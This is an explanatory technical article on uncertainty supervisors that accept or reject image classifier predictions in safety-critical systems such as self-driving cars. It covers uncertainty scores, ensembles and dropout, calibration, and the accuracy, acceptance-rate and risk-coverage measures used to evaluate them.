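# Uncertainty supervisors for image classifiers: effects on accuracy and on driving safety

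## What a supervisor adds to an image classifier

An uncertainty supervisor is a software component that checks each of a neural network's predictions as the system runs and blocks those that are too uncertain. Engineers have proposed supervisors for self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and aircraft landing, where a wrong prediction can injure people. When a supervisor blocks a prediction, the rest of the system has to work without it, and how well it does so matters as much as the blocking.

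Suppose a car's camera photographs a speed-limit sign and sends the picture to an image classifier, a neural network that has learned from labelled examples to sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. In this simplified example, the classes are "30", "80" and "stop", and the classifier returns "30". Without a supervisor, that prediction goes straight to the speed control. A supervisor first computes an uncertainty score for the picture, which should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be wrong, and compares it with a threshold that the engineers chose in advance. If the score is below the threshold, the supervisor accepts the prediction and the speed control uses it. Otherwise, the supervisor rejects the prediction and the car uses a fallback, such as keeping to the limit stored in its map or handing control to the driver.

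In *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, Weiss and Tonella (2021) argue that a network needs a supervisor because nobody can collect training data for every kind of weather, light and road, so the network's error probability can be low but never zero. They mention a self-driving car that crashed into an overturned truck, probably because its training data contained too few overturned trucks. As fallbacks, they suggest that a car stop at the side of the street and that an online photo service pass the picture to a human.

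### Why the classifier always answers

Classifiers typically end in a softmax layer. The earlier layers compute one raw score per class, $z_1, z_2, \dots$, and the softmax layer turns these into outputs:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Each output lies between 0 and 1, and the outputs add up to 1, so people often read them as probabilities. The prediction is the class with the largest output.

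Suppose a clean photograph of the sign produces raw scores of 6 for "30", 2 for "80" and 0 for "stop". The outputs are then 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002. Snow across half the sign might change the raw scores to 3, 2.5 and 0, and the outputs to 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03. The prediction is "30" both times. One simple uncertainty score is 1 minus the largest output, which gives 0.02 for the clean sign and 0.40 for the snowy one. A supervisor with a threshold of 0.25 accepts the first prediction and rejects the second.

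Now suppose the camera photographs a brick wall. None of the three classes is right, but the network has no output for "none of these", so it still computes three raw scores, which the softmax layer converts into outputs that add up to 1. The largest output can still be close to 1. If the wall's raw scores are 1, −3 and −5, each 5 lower than the clean sign's, the outputs are again 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002, because softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. The supervisor then computes an uncertainty of 0.02 and accepts the wall as a speed limit.

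These numbers are invented, but softmax confidence does have this weakness. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, notes that the largest softmax output tends to be overconfident on ambiguous and unrecognizable inputs, and Weiss and Tonella report the common criticism that softmax confidence lacks a sound theoretical basis. Still, a supervisor doesn't need true probabilities. It only needs a score that ranks wrong predictions above correct ones, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that softmax outputs are good candidates for such a score.

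### Blocking a prediction does not correct it

The classifier read the snowy sign correctly, but the supervisor rejected the prediction, so the car lost a correct answer. If the classifier had returned "80", the same rejection would have kept a wrong speed limit from reaching the speed control, but the classifier would still have been wrong. The supervisor does not produce a better answer in either case.

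A supervisor of this kind accepts or rejects the classifier's predictions but does not change them. The classifier's accuracy over all the camera's images is therefore the same with or without a supervisor. A supervisor can raise the share of correct predictions among the accepted images, and any claim that it "improves accuracy" has to mean that. The claim also has to come with the acceptance rate, the share of inputs that the supervisor lets through, because a supervisor that rejects everything never passes on an error but leaves the car with no predictions to use.

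A supervisor can change the classifier's predictions in one case, when the two are trained as a single model. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, sorts designs by how data flows between the part that predicts and the part that rejects. A separated design filters images before the classifier runs. A dependent design, like the one in the traffic-sign example, uses the classifier's output. In an integrated design, rejection is one more possible output of a single model, and learning to reject can alter what the model predicts. An experiment on an integrated design therefore measures the combined effect of changing the classifier and selecting among its predictions. Adding a supervisor to a network that has finished training only selects among its predictions.

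### Where the uncertainty comes from

*Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022), the extended version of their earlier study, distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model, for example because it had too little training data or has an unsuitable architecture. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from what the model has to predict, so even the best possible model would sometimes be wrong.

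Handwritten digits illustrate the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If a shape could be either a 1 or a 4 and only the writer could tell which, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and more training would not remove it. The remedy is a more informative input, such as a second photograph of a road sign taken when the car is closer. A four written as a Roman numeral is clear to a human reader, but a network that was never trained on Roman numerals has no basis for the right answer. This uncertainty is epistemic, and adding Roman numerals to the training data could remove it. Training could in principle remove all epistemic uncertainty, but the range of possible images is far too large to do so in practice.

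Four kinds of difficult image recur in the experiments. A shifted input, such as the snowy sign, has a correct class but differs from the training data. An outlier, such as the brick wall, belongs to none of the classes the network has learned. For an ambiguous input, more than one class has a real chance of being correct. An adversarial input is one that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a particular network fail. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, tested supervisors on all four kinds and found that those best at detecting ambiguous images did worse on the other three.

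The right fallback also depends on the cause of the uncertainty. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If a patient has an implant and the training data contained hardly any implants, a doctor can easily read the image, and the doctor's label can be used in the next round of training. If the image does not contain enough information, a second opinion on the same image will not resolve the uncertainty, and a probability that reflects it is more useful to the patient. If the uploaded picture is not an ultrasound image, the system should reject it and raise an alert. A supervisor that applies one threshold to one score cannot distinguish these cases, so it rejects any of the three that it detects and leaves the fallback to determine which one it is.

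### Origins of the idea

The option to reject is older than modern neural networks. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, published a paper on machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. Worn print and electrical noise made some characters hard to tell apart. A simple machine of the time could compute one output per character and reject whenever the second-highest output came too close to the highest. Chow worked out the best possible rule. Let $p_i$ be how often character $i$ occurs and $F(v \mid a_i)$ the probability density of the observed signal $v$ when the printed character is $i$. The machine should reject when

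$$\max_i \; p_i F(v \mid a_i) < \beta \sum_i p_i F(v \mid a_i)$$

where $\beta$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing both sides by the sum makes the meaning plain: reject when the most probable character, given the signal, has a probability below $\beta$. Chow proved that no other rule with the same rejection rate has a lower error rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, later derived a general relation between the two rates.

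Chow's proof does not extend to the similar rule of comparing a neural network's largest softmax output with a threshold, because it assumes that the designer knows the true probabilities, including the statistics of the noise. Chow conceded that realistic estimates of the noise are hard to get. A neural network only estimates the probabilities, and nothing guarantees that the estimate is good for a snowy sign or a brick wall. Whether thresholding works for a given network therefore has to be measured.

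Machine-learning researchers studied the idea as selective classification, and Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep networks. They pair a classifier with a selection function that outputs 1 to keep the prediction and 0 to replace it with "don't know". Much of the earlier work set the threshold for rejecting a prediction by weighing the harm of an error against the harm of a rejection. Geifman and El-Yaniv doubted that anyone could meaningfully quantify those harms for an autopilot that disengages. Their method instead takes a tolerable error rate from the user and uses labelled examples to find a threshold that keeps errors within that rate with high probability.

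The word "supervisor" comes from engineering. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, started from ISO 26262, the safety standard for automotive software, which calls for methods such as source-code review. Such methods make little sense for a network of millions of numerical weights, so the team proposed a supervisor that detects unfamiliar input at run time and redirects the software to a "safe-track", a simpler program without machine learning that engineers can certify by conventional means.

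That supervisor checks for images unlike the training data, whereas Weiss and Tonella's checks for predictions that are likely to be wrong. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), citing earlier work by Guerin and others, call unfamiliarity a rough proxy for error at best, since a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. They also observe that the research communities working on run-time monitoring have largely developed in isolation. One result is that the same few things have many different names.

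| Meaning | Names in the literature |
|---|---|
| Component that accepts or rejects predictions | *supervisor* in Weiss and Tonella; *monitor* in Dario and colleagues; *rejector* in Hendrickx and colleagues; *selection function* in Geifman and El-Yaniv |
| Acceptance rate | *coverage* in Geifman and El-Yaniv; 1 minus the *reject probability* in Chow |
| Share of wrong predictions among accepted inputs | *selective risk* in Geifman and El-Yaniv |
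| Shifted input | *corrupted* input in Weiss and colleagues; a case of *covariate shift* in Dario and colleagues |
| Outlier | *invalid* input in Weiss and colleagues; a case of *semantic shift* in Dario and colleagues |

Some differences in terminology also affect the reported figures. Chow's 1957 error rate divides the accepted errors by all inputs, while selective risk divides them by the accepted inputs only. If a supervisor rejects 100 of 1,000 images and 18 of the remaining 900 predictions are wrong, Chow's error rate is 1.8% and the selective risk is 2%. The gap widens as the supervisor rejects more images. Henriksson and colleagues use "outlier" for photographs of roads at night or in rain when the training data shows dry daylight, and they count every prediction on an outlier as an error. Most other authors would call those images shifted and would count the network's correct predictions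 on them as correct.

### From the network to the vehicle

Model-level tests run the network alone on stored data and count correct predictions. System-level tests run the whole vehicle, real or simulated, with the network's outputs driving it, and count collisions or lane departures. Weiss and Tonella point out that researchers have, with few exceptions, evaluated supervisors at the model level, although supervisors are meant to prevent system failures. The two levels coincide for a service that labels photographs but are at most correlated for a car. One misread frame may do no harm if the next is read correctly, and a car that brakes hard on a motorway because its supervisor rejected a prediction may cause an accident.

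A supervisor can keep a wrong prediction from causing a system failure only if it rejects the prediction and the fallback is itself safe. Weiss and Tonella write that, with a supervisor in place, the network's faults do not propagate into system failures, which is too strong as worded. They add that a complex system also needs a properly designed policy for recovering from faults.

Evaluating a supervisor therefore means checking whether accuracy rises on the inputs it accepts, how many others it rejects to achieve this, and whether the vehicle becomes safer.

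## How the uncertainty score is computed

A supervisor compares a single uncertainty score with a threshold, so it can only be as good as that score. The scores that need the least computation come straight from the softmax output, which the classifier computes anyway. Others need several predictions for the same image, or a stored record of the features the network computed for its training images.

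### Scores from a single output

Take the softmax output for one image and sort it, so that $p_{(1)}$ is the largest of the $K$ values and $p_{(2)}$ the second largest. Three scores are common:

$$u_{\text{max}} = 1 - p_{(1)} \qquad u_{\text{margin}} = 1 - \left(p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}\right) \qquad u_{\text{entropy}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

One measure uses the maximum softmax score, and another uses the margin between the two largest scores. Weiss and Tonella define both as confidences, and subtracting each from 1 gives an uncertainty. A third measure, softmax entropy, uses the scores of all classes. It is 0 when one class has the whole output and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes have equal shares. For three classes, the maximum is about 1.10.

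The clean and the snowy speed-limit sign from the earlier example give these values:

| Output for "30", "80" and "stop" | 1 − maximum | 1 − margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sign: 0.980, 0.018, 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.038 | 0.105 |
| Snowy sign: 0.60, 0.37, 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

All three scores rank the snowy sign as more uncertain. Their scales differ, so a threshold chosen for one score is meaningless for another.

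With only two classes, the three scores always rank images in the same order, because each depends only on the larger output and falls as that output grows. With three or more classes, they can disagree. For example, one image might have outputs of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. The first is far more uncertain by the margin score (0.99 against 0.78) because its top two classes are almost tied. The second is slightly more uncertain by the maximum softmax score (0.52 against 0.50). It is also clearly more uncertain by entropy (1.05 against 0.74), because its probability is spread across all three classes.

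These scores take only a few arithmetic operations per image to compute and work with any classifier that has a softmax layer, without retraining. None of them distinguishes the brick wall from the clean sign, because both images produce the same softmax output.

### Getting several predictions for one image

The network's output for the picture of the wall came from one set of weights. Many other sets would fit the training images about equally well but could produce different outputs for the wall. The spread of outputs from several such networks on the same picture is therefore a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

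Bayesian neural networks are the principled form of this idea. They have a probability distribution over their weights in place of one fixed value per weight. Bayes' rule gives that distribution:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{\int p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $D$ for the training data and $p(\theta)$ for the distribution the designer assumed before training. The integral runs over every possible setting of the weights, so computing it exactly is intractable for networks of practical size. Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and Flipout layers are practical substitutes.

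**Monte Carlo dropout** uses the dropout layers that many networks already contain. During training, these layers set each neuron's output to 0 with a fixed probability to reduce overfitting. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training, but for this method they leave it on and run the network, say, 20 times on the same image. Each run drops different neurons and returns a somewhat different softmax output. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that training with dropout can count as approximate Bayesian inference.

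A network that already has dropout layers needs no extra training, but every image requires 20 runs. The runs can happen in parallel, although Weiss and Tonella point out that small devices may lack the hardware for it. They tried dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that 0.2 to 0.3 generally worked well. Very high rates made the scores worse, even though raising the rate gives more variation.

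**Deep ensembles** run several separately trained networks on each image and average their softmax outputs. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained networks with the same architecture on the same data, but gave each one different random starting weights and a different random data order. They recommended five networks by default. They also tried training each network on its own random resample of the data, an older way to make ensemble members differ. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples, and the results were worse.

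An ensemble of five requires training and storing five networks and running all of them on each image. It is also a different classifier, because the class with the highest average may be one that none of the networks would have chosen alone. Weiss and Tonella found that ensembles were often more accurate than a single network even before a supervisor rejected any inputs. A fair test of the supervisor should therefore use the ensemble's unsupervised accuracy as the baseline, because using a single network's accuracy would credit the supervisor with the gain from averaging.

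**Flipout** is used in networks that learn a distribution for each weight, usually a mean and a spread. Each run draws fresh weights, so repeated runs on one image give different outputs, as with dropout. During training, the network learns from batches of images, and drawing separate random weights for every image takes too much memory and computation. Sharing one draw across the batch takes less of both, but then all the images have the same random error, which does not average out.

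In *Flipout*, Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018) draw one set of random deviations for the whole batch and flip their signs in a different random pattern for each image. If a weight has a mean of 0.5 and the shared deviation is 0.1, the weight is 0.6 for some images and 0.4 for others. The deviations are symmetric around zero, so a flipped deviation is as likely as the original, and the training signal stays correct on average. It also becomes much less noisy.

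Flipout uses two matrix multiplications instead of the one used with a shared draw, which roughly doubles the computation for each run and each training step. When Weiss and Tonella replaced the ordinary layers of a traffic-sign classifier with Flipout layers, some training runs never produced a usable network. Replacing only a few of the layers solved the problem.

The time and memory needed to compute the score at run time depend on the network. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) measured both in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, using a small steering network on a desktop processor, with the runs in parallel. An ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image and an ensemble of 50 took 17.7. Monte Carlo dropout took 13.6 milliseconds with 32 runs and 46.9 with 128. A camera that delivers 30 images a second leaves about 33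 milliseconds for each, so every setup except dropout with 128 runs would have kept up. The 50 networks needed 1.37 gigabytes of memory, against 635 megabytes for dropout. A large image classifier would need far more time and memory.

### From several predictions to one score

Repeated prediction yields $T$ softmax outputs for an image, which the supervisor must combine into one uncertainty score. Below, $p_k^{(t)}$ denotes the output of run $t$ for class $k$, $\bar p_k$ the average over all runs, and $H$ entropy. Four measures are common.

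- **Variation ratio** is the share of runs whose top class differs from the overall prediction.
- **Mean softmax** is the highest average output, $\max_k \bar p_k$. It is a confidence, so the uncertainty is 1 minus it.
- **Predictive entropy** is the entropy of the averaged output, $H(\bar p)$.
- **Mutual information** is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy of the single runs, $H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p^{(t)})$.

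Suppose five runs on a snowy sign return these invented outputs:

| Run | "30" | "80" | "stop" | Entropy of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Average | 0.580 | 0.376 | 0.044 | 0.64 |

The prediction is "30". Two of the five runs put "80" first, so the variation ratio is 0.40. The mean softmax is 0.58, which gives an uncertainty of 0.42. The entropy of the averaged output is 0.82, and subtracting the average entropy of the runs, 0.64, leaves a mutual information of 0.18.

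Two other images, both hypothetical, show how the measures differ. For a blurred sign, all five runs return the same probabilities (0.580, 0.376 and 0.044). For a strange sign, three runs assign probability 1 to "30" and two assign probability 1 to "80".

| Measure | Snowy sign | Blurred sign | Strange sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation ratio | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 − mean softmax | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
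| Predictive entropy | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Mutual information | 0.18 | 0 | 0.67 |

Mean softmax and predictive entropy depend only on the average over the runs, so they give the snowy and the blurred sign the same score. Mutual information measures only the disagreement between runs. It is highest for the strange sign, where each run is confident but their predictions conflict, and 0 for the blurred sign, where every run gives the same uncertain prediction.

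Mutual information is therefore useful for choosing which images the network should learn from next. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (2017) uses it this way, treating it as the expected gain in information about the model's weights from learning an image's label. But a supervisor that relies on mutual information can miss errors that come from ambiguous images, which are harmful even when the runs agree. If the averaged probabilities are right, the prediction "30" for the blurred sign is wrong 42% of the time, and such a supervisor accepts it.

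With five runs and three classes, the most common top class appears at least twice, so variation ratio can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. Suppose an engineer wants to reject 5% of correct predictions and sets the threshold using 1,000 correctly classified images, of which 900 score 0, 60 score 0.2, 30 score 0.4 and 10 score 0.6. A threshold of 0.4 rejects 4%, a threshold of 0.2 rejects 10%, and no threshold rejects a share in between. A wrong prediction on which all five runs agree also scores 0, so the supervisor can't block it without blocking every prediction.

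More runs make the steps finer. Weiss and Tonella found that about 20 runs or networks were enough for the other measures, but that variation ratio might need substantially more to achieve a chosen false-alarm rate. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* instead defines "variation ratio" as 1 minus the highest average probability. By that definition, the snowy sign scores 0.42 instead of 0.40, and the score is continuous.

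### Distance from the training images

The network turns an image into a list of internal numbers, called features, which the final layer uses to compute its raw scores. A distance score measures how far these features are from those of the training images. An image whose features are far from all of them gets a high score, regardless of the softmax output.

A toy classifier shows why this can help. Suppose it has two features, $a$ and $b$, and its final layer computes the raw scores from $a$ alone. Training pictures of the "30" sign have $a$ near 3 and $b$ near 0. A brick wall produces $a = 3$ and $b = 40$. The wall gets the same softmax output as an ordinary sign, and so the same value for every score computed from that output, but its features lie about 40 units from those of the signs.

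Real networks use all their features to some degree, but Shin and Kim (2026) show in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that a similar blind spot remains. Around any given image, the maximum softmax score changes fastest along one direction in feature space, and small steps at right angles to it leave the score practically unchanged. In ViT-B/16, a widely used classifier with 768 features, this applies to 767 of 768 directions. The argument holds only near a given image, since the sensitive direction differs from image to image and a large enough change in the features can still move the score. It also doesn't show that the other 767 directions contain any sign of an error.

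The simplest distance score uses one central point per class. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, collected the features of correctly classified reference images, rescaled each feature by its usual spread, and averaged them within each class to get a centre $c_k$. For a new image with rescaled features $v$ and predicted class $\hat y$, the score is

$$u_{\text{dist}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left(v_i - c_{\hat y,i}\right)^2}$$

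where $d$ is the number of features, 512 in that network. The score needs one run of the network and one stored centre per class. Shin and Kim instead measure the distance to the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class. That copes better with classes whose features don't form a neat round cluster, but it requires the stored features of all the correctly classified training images and a search among those of the predicted class.

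An unusual image is not always misclassified, and Gogulapati found that distance ranked errors less well than the maximum softmax score on ordinary test photographs. Shin and Kim therefore first remove the main directions of variation in the features, which mostly reflect differences between classes that the softmax output already captures. They then measure distance in what remains and combine the result with the maximum softmax score. Some driving studies use autoencoder monitors, which apply a related idea to the camera image itself. A second network reconstructs the image, and a poor reconstruction raises the uncertainty score.

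### Uncertainty about a steering angle

Many driving studies use a network that outputs a steering angle. This is regression, the prediction of a quantity, and it involves no softmax layer. The usual substitute is the variance of repeated predictions. If $T$ runs or networks predict the angles $a_1, \dots, a_T$ with mean $\bar a$, the car steers by $\bar a$ and the score is

$$u_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (a_t - \bar a)^2$$

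Suppose five networks predict 1.5, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.5 degrees on a sunny road. The mean is 2.0 degrees and the variance is 0.12. At night in snow they predict −4, −2, 1, 6 and 9 degrees. The mean is again 2.0, but the variance is 23.6. Grewal and colleagues computed this kind of score for every camera image as a simulated car drove, using Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles.

Variance measures disagreement between the networks, so it has the same gap as mutual information. For example, the human drivers in the training data might have passed an obstacle on the left half of the time and on the right the other half. Networks trained to minimise squared error, as those of Grewal's team were, tend towards the average of the two, which steers straight at the obstacle. If all five networks learn that average, the variance is close to 0.

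Lakshminarayanan and colleagues offered a partial remedy. Each of their networks outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and its own estimate of the variance, $\sigma_m^2$, and training penalises

$$\frac{\ln \sigma_m^2}{2} + \frac{(y - \mu_m)^2}{2\sigma_m^2}$$

where $y$ is the correct value. A network can lower the second term by reporting a large variance where its errors are large, but the first term makes a large variance costly everywhere else. The total uncertainty is the average of the reported variances plus the variance of the means. In the obstacle example, the first part would be large even when the second was 0. On a small artificial problem, they found that this score described the uncertainty better than disagreement alone.

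### Calibration and ranking

People often judge uncertainty scores by their calibration. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) measures calibration by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Older classifiers tend to be overconfident, but on familiar images, the newer ones tested in the paper, such as ConvNeXt, were right more often than their confidence implied.

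A supervisor's uncertainty score should rank wrong predictions above correct ones. A common measure of ranking quality is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

A confidence score can be well calibrated without helping a supervisor separate correct predictions from wrong ones. For example, a classifier that is right on 90% of images and reports a confidence of 0.9 for every image is perfectly calibrated, but the supervisor can't use identical scores to decide which predictions to reject. A poorly calibrated score can still separate them. If a classifier reports 0.60 for every correct prediction and 0.55 for every wrong one, a threshold between the two values removes every error.

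It follows that rescaling cannot improve a supervisor. Let $g$ be any strictly increasing function. Then for two images $x$ and $x'$,

$$u(x) < u(x') \iff g(u(x)) < g(u(x'))$$

so the order of the images stays the same. The threshold $t$ can move along with the scores, since $u(x) < t$ exactly when $g(u(x)) < g(t)$. Take uncertainties of 0.02, 0.40 and 0.55 with a threshold of 0.25, and square everything. The scores become 0.0004, 0.16 and 0.3025, the threshold becomes 0.0625, and the supervisor still accepts only the first image. The acceptance rate and the supervised accuracy are therefore identical. Weiss and Tonella use the same fact to simplify the score for regression: whether a supervisor works with the variance, its square root or the variance plus a constant makes no difference.

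Temperature scaling, the most widely used calibration method, is a partial exception. It divides all the raw scores by one constant, the temperature, before the softmax layer. The predicted class stays the same, but two images can swap order when ranked by confidence. For example, an image with raw scores of 10, 9 and 0 has a maximum softmax score of 0.73, and another with raw scores of 1.8, 0 and 0 has 0.75. At a temperature of 2, these values become 0.62 and 0.55, so the first image now has the higher score. Rabanser notes that such swaps are rare in practice. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, conclude that better selection requires scores that truly reorder the images, such as those from ensembles or from internal features.

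Calibration matters when someone reads the threshold as a probability, for instance in a rule that the car must be 90% sure of a speed limit. An engineer who sets the threshold by counting errors on labelled images doesn't need it. Such a probability rule is also unreliable, because a calibration correction that works on clean images may fail when the weather changes. Temperature scaling, one such correction, cut ConvNeXt's average calibration gap on ordinary photographs from 9.4 to 1.6 percentage points. But Hekler and colleagues found that every correction they tried worsened the calibration of EVA, another recent classifier, on heavily corrupted images.

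## How rejection changes measured accuracy

A threshold divides a set of test images into those the supervisor accepts and those it rejects. Weiss and Tonella evaluate the classifier and the supervisor together with two figures:

$$a = \frac{\text{accepted images}}{\text{all images}} \qquad s = \frac{\text{accepted images with a correct prediction}}{\text{accepted images}}$$

Here $a$ is the acceptance rate and $s$ is the supervised accuracy. A stricter threshold usually raises $s$ and lowers $a$. If the supervisor accepts no images, $s$ is undefined. If it accepts only ten, an $s$ of 100% is weak evidence.

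### An example with 1,000 images

In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels 1,000 test images and gets 820 right. A supervisor then rejects 90 of the wrong predictions and 80 of the correct ones.

| | Without supervisor | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions delivered | 820 | 740 |
| Wrong predictions delivered | 180 | 90 |
| Images left to the fallback | 0 | 170 |
| Accuracy of delivered predictions | 82% | 89.2% |

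Rejection lowers the chance that a prediction given to a user is wrong from 18% to 10.8%. Accuracy rises by only 7.2 percentage points, but the number of wrong answers that reach users halves. Users also lose 80 correct answers, and whoever runs the fallback has to handle the 170 rejected images.

Whether the whole system gets more answers right depends on that fallback. If an online photo service sends the 170 rejected pictures to an employee who labels them all correctly, the service gets 910 of 1,000 right. If it returns no label for them, it gets only 740 right, fewer than without rejection. The service breaks even if the fallback labels 80 of the 170 rejected pictures correctly (47%), as many as the classifier would have. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) counts images that go to a radiologist neither as diagnosed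 nor as correctly classified.

In a car, no employee can check a rejected image, so each of the 80 lost readings might make the car slow down or hand over control for no reason. Supervised accuracy doesn't count these unnecessary reactions.

### When accuracy rises

Let $e$ be the error rate over all images, $e_A$ the error rate among accepted images and $e_R$ the error rate among rejected ones. The overall rate is a weighted average of the other two:

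$$e = a\,e_A + (1-a)\,e_R$$

Supervised accuracy is $1 - e_A$ and unsupervised accuracy is $1 - e$, so the gain is $e - e_A$. Solving the equation above for $e_A$ and substituting gives

$$s - (1 - e) = \frac{1-a}{a}\,(e_R - e)$$

In the example, $a$ is 0.83, $e_R$ is 90/170 or 0.529, and $e$ is 0.18. The gain is 0.205 × 0.349, or 7.2 percentage points, as in the table.

Accuracy therefore rises whenever the rejected predictions are wrong more often than predictions in general, and falls if they are wrong less often. The condition for a rise is easy to meet, since 31 wrong predictions among the 170 rejected would have been enough.

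A supervisor that rejects images at random does not improve accuracy on average, because $e_R$ then equals $e$. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules, uses random rejection as its baseline because it leaves the error rate among accepted inputs the same at every acceptance rate. Rejecting 170 images at random would still cut the wrong answers delivered from 180 to about 149 because the system would deliver fewer answers. A fall in that count alone is therefore not evidence that the uncertainty score works.

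A supervisor that rejects few images can change accuracy only slightly, because the factor $(1-a)/a$ is then small. It is about 0.01 when the supervisor rejects 1% of images, 0.11 at 10% and 1 at 50%. For the classifier with 82% accuracy, rejecting 1% of images can add at most 0.8 percentage points, even if every rejected prediction is wrong. A classifier that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, which would mean removing every error. For good classifiers, the drop in the error rate is therefore more informative than the rise in accuracy.

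### One number for both figures

To compare supervisors, Weiss and Tonella combine the two figures into an S-score. The $S_1$-score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either figure is low. A weight $\beta$ shifts the balance:

$$S_1 = \frac{2}{1/s + 1/a} \qquad S_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{s\,a}{\beta^2 s + a}$$

Values of $\beta$ below 1 give more weight to accuracy. In the example, $S_1$ is 0.86 with the supervisor. Without it, the acceptance rate is 1 and the accuracy is 0.82, which gives a better $S_1$ of 0.90.

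Even a perfect supervisor would not raise $S_1$ in this example. If it rejected exactly the 180 wrong predictions, supervised accuracy would be 1 and the acceptance rate 0.82. Without a supervisor, these two values are swapped, and $S_1$ is 0.90 in both cases because the formula treats them alike. With $\beta = 0.5$, the ranking reverses, and the example's original supervisor scores 0.88 against 0.85 for no supervisor.

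The $S_1$-score is thus a poor guide to whether a system needs a supervisor. It is more useful for comparing supervisors whose thresholds are all set for the same target false-alarm rate, which was Weiss and Tonella's purpose.

### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among accepted images against the acceptance rate for every threshold. It is drawn by sorting the test images from least to most uncertain, accepting them one at a time, and recording the error rate among the accepted images after each step. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) gives an example for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The classifier was wrong on 29% of all test images but on only about 6% of the half with the highest softmax confidence.

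The best possible curve belongs to a supervisor that ranks every wrong prediction as more uncertain than every correct one. If the unsupervised accuracy is $p$, the highest possible supervised accuracy at acceptance rate $a$ is

$$\bar s(a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \le p \\ p/a & \text{if } a > p \end{cases}$$

Rabanser and Papernot call this the perfect-ordering bound. With perfect ordering, the CIFAR-100 classifier could have made no errors at any acceptance rate up to 71%. In the 1,000-image example, the bound at 83% acceptance is 98.8%, which is 9.6 points above the supervisor's accuracy of 89.2%.

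A real supervisor usually can't close that gap, because the bound assumes perfect knowledge of which predictions are wrong. For example, 100 copies of the blurred speed-limit sign would all get the same score, so no threshold could separate the 42 or so wrong predictions from the rest. Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources: ambiguous images, a classifier too limited for the task, a score that ranks images badly, chance effects in a small test set, and practical problems such as shifted inputs. The size of the gap alone doesn't identify the source, and only some of the five stem from the supervisor.

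### Areas under the curve

Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). If $R_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ least uncertain of $N$ images,

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

A lower AURC is better. For a classifier with an error rate of 18%, a random ranking gives an AURC of about 0.18. A perfect ranking gives about 0.017, using the approximation $e + (1-e)\ln(1-e)$, where $e$ is the error rate. AURC depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the ranking, so a low value can come from either.

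Geifman and colleagues try to isolate the quality of the ranking by subtracting the AURC of the perfect ranking from the measured AURC. They call the difference excess AURC, and it equals the area between the perfect-ordering bound and the actual accuracy curve. However, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that excess AURC still depends on the classifier's overall accuracy.

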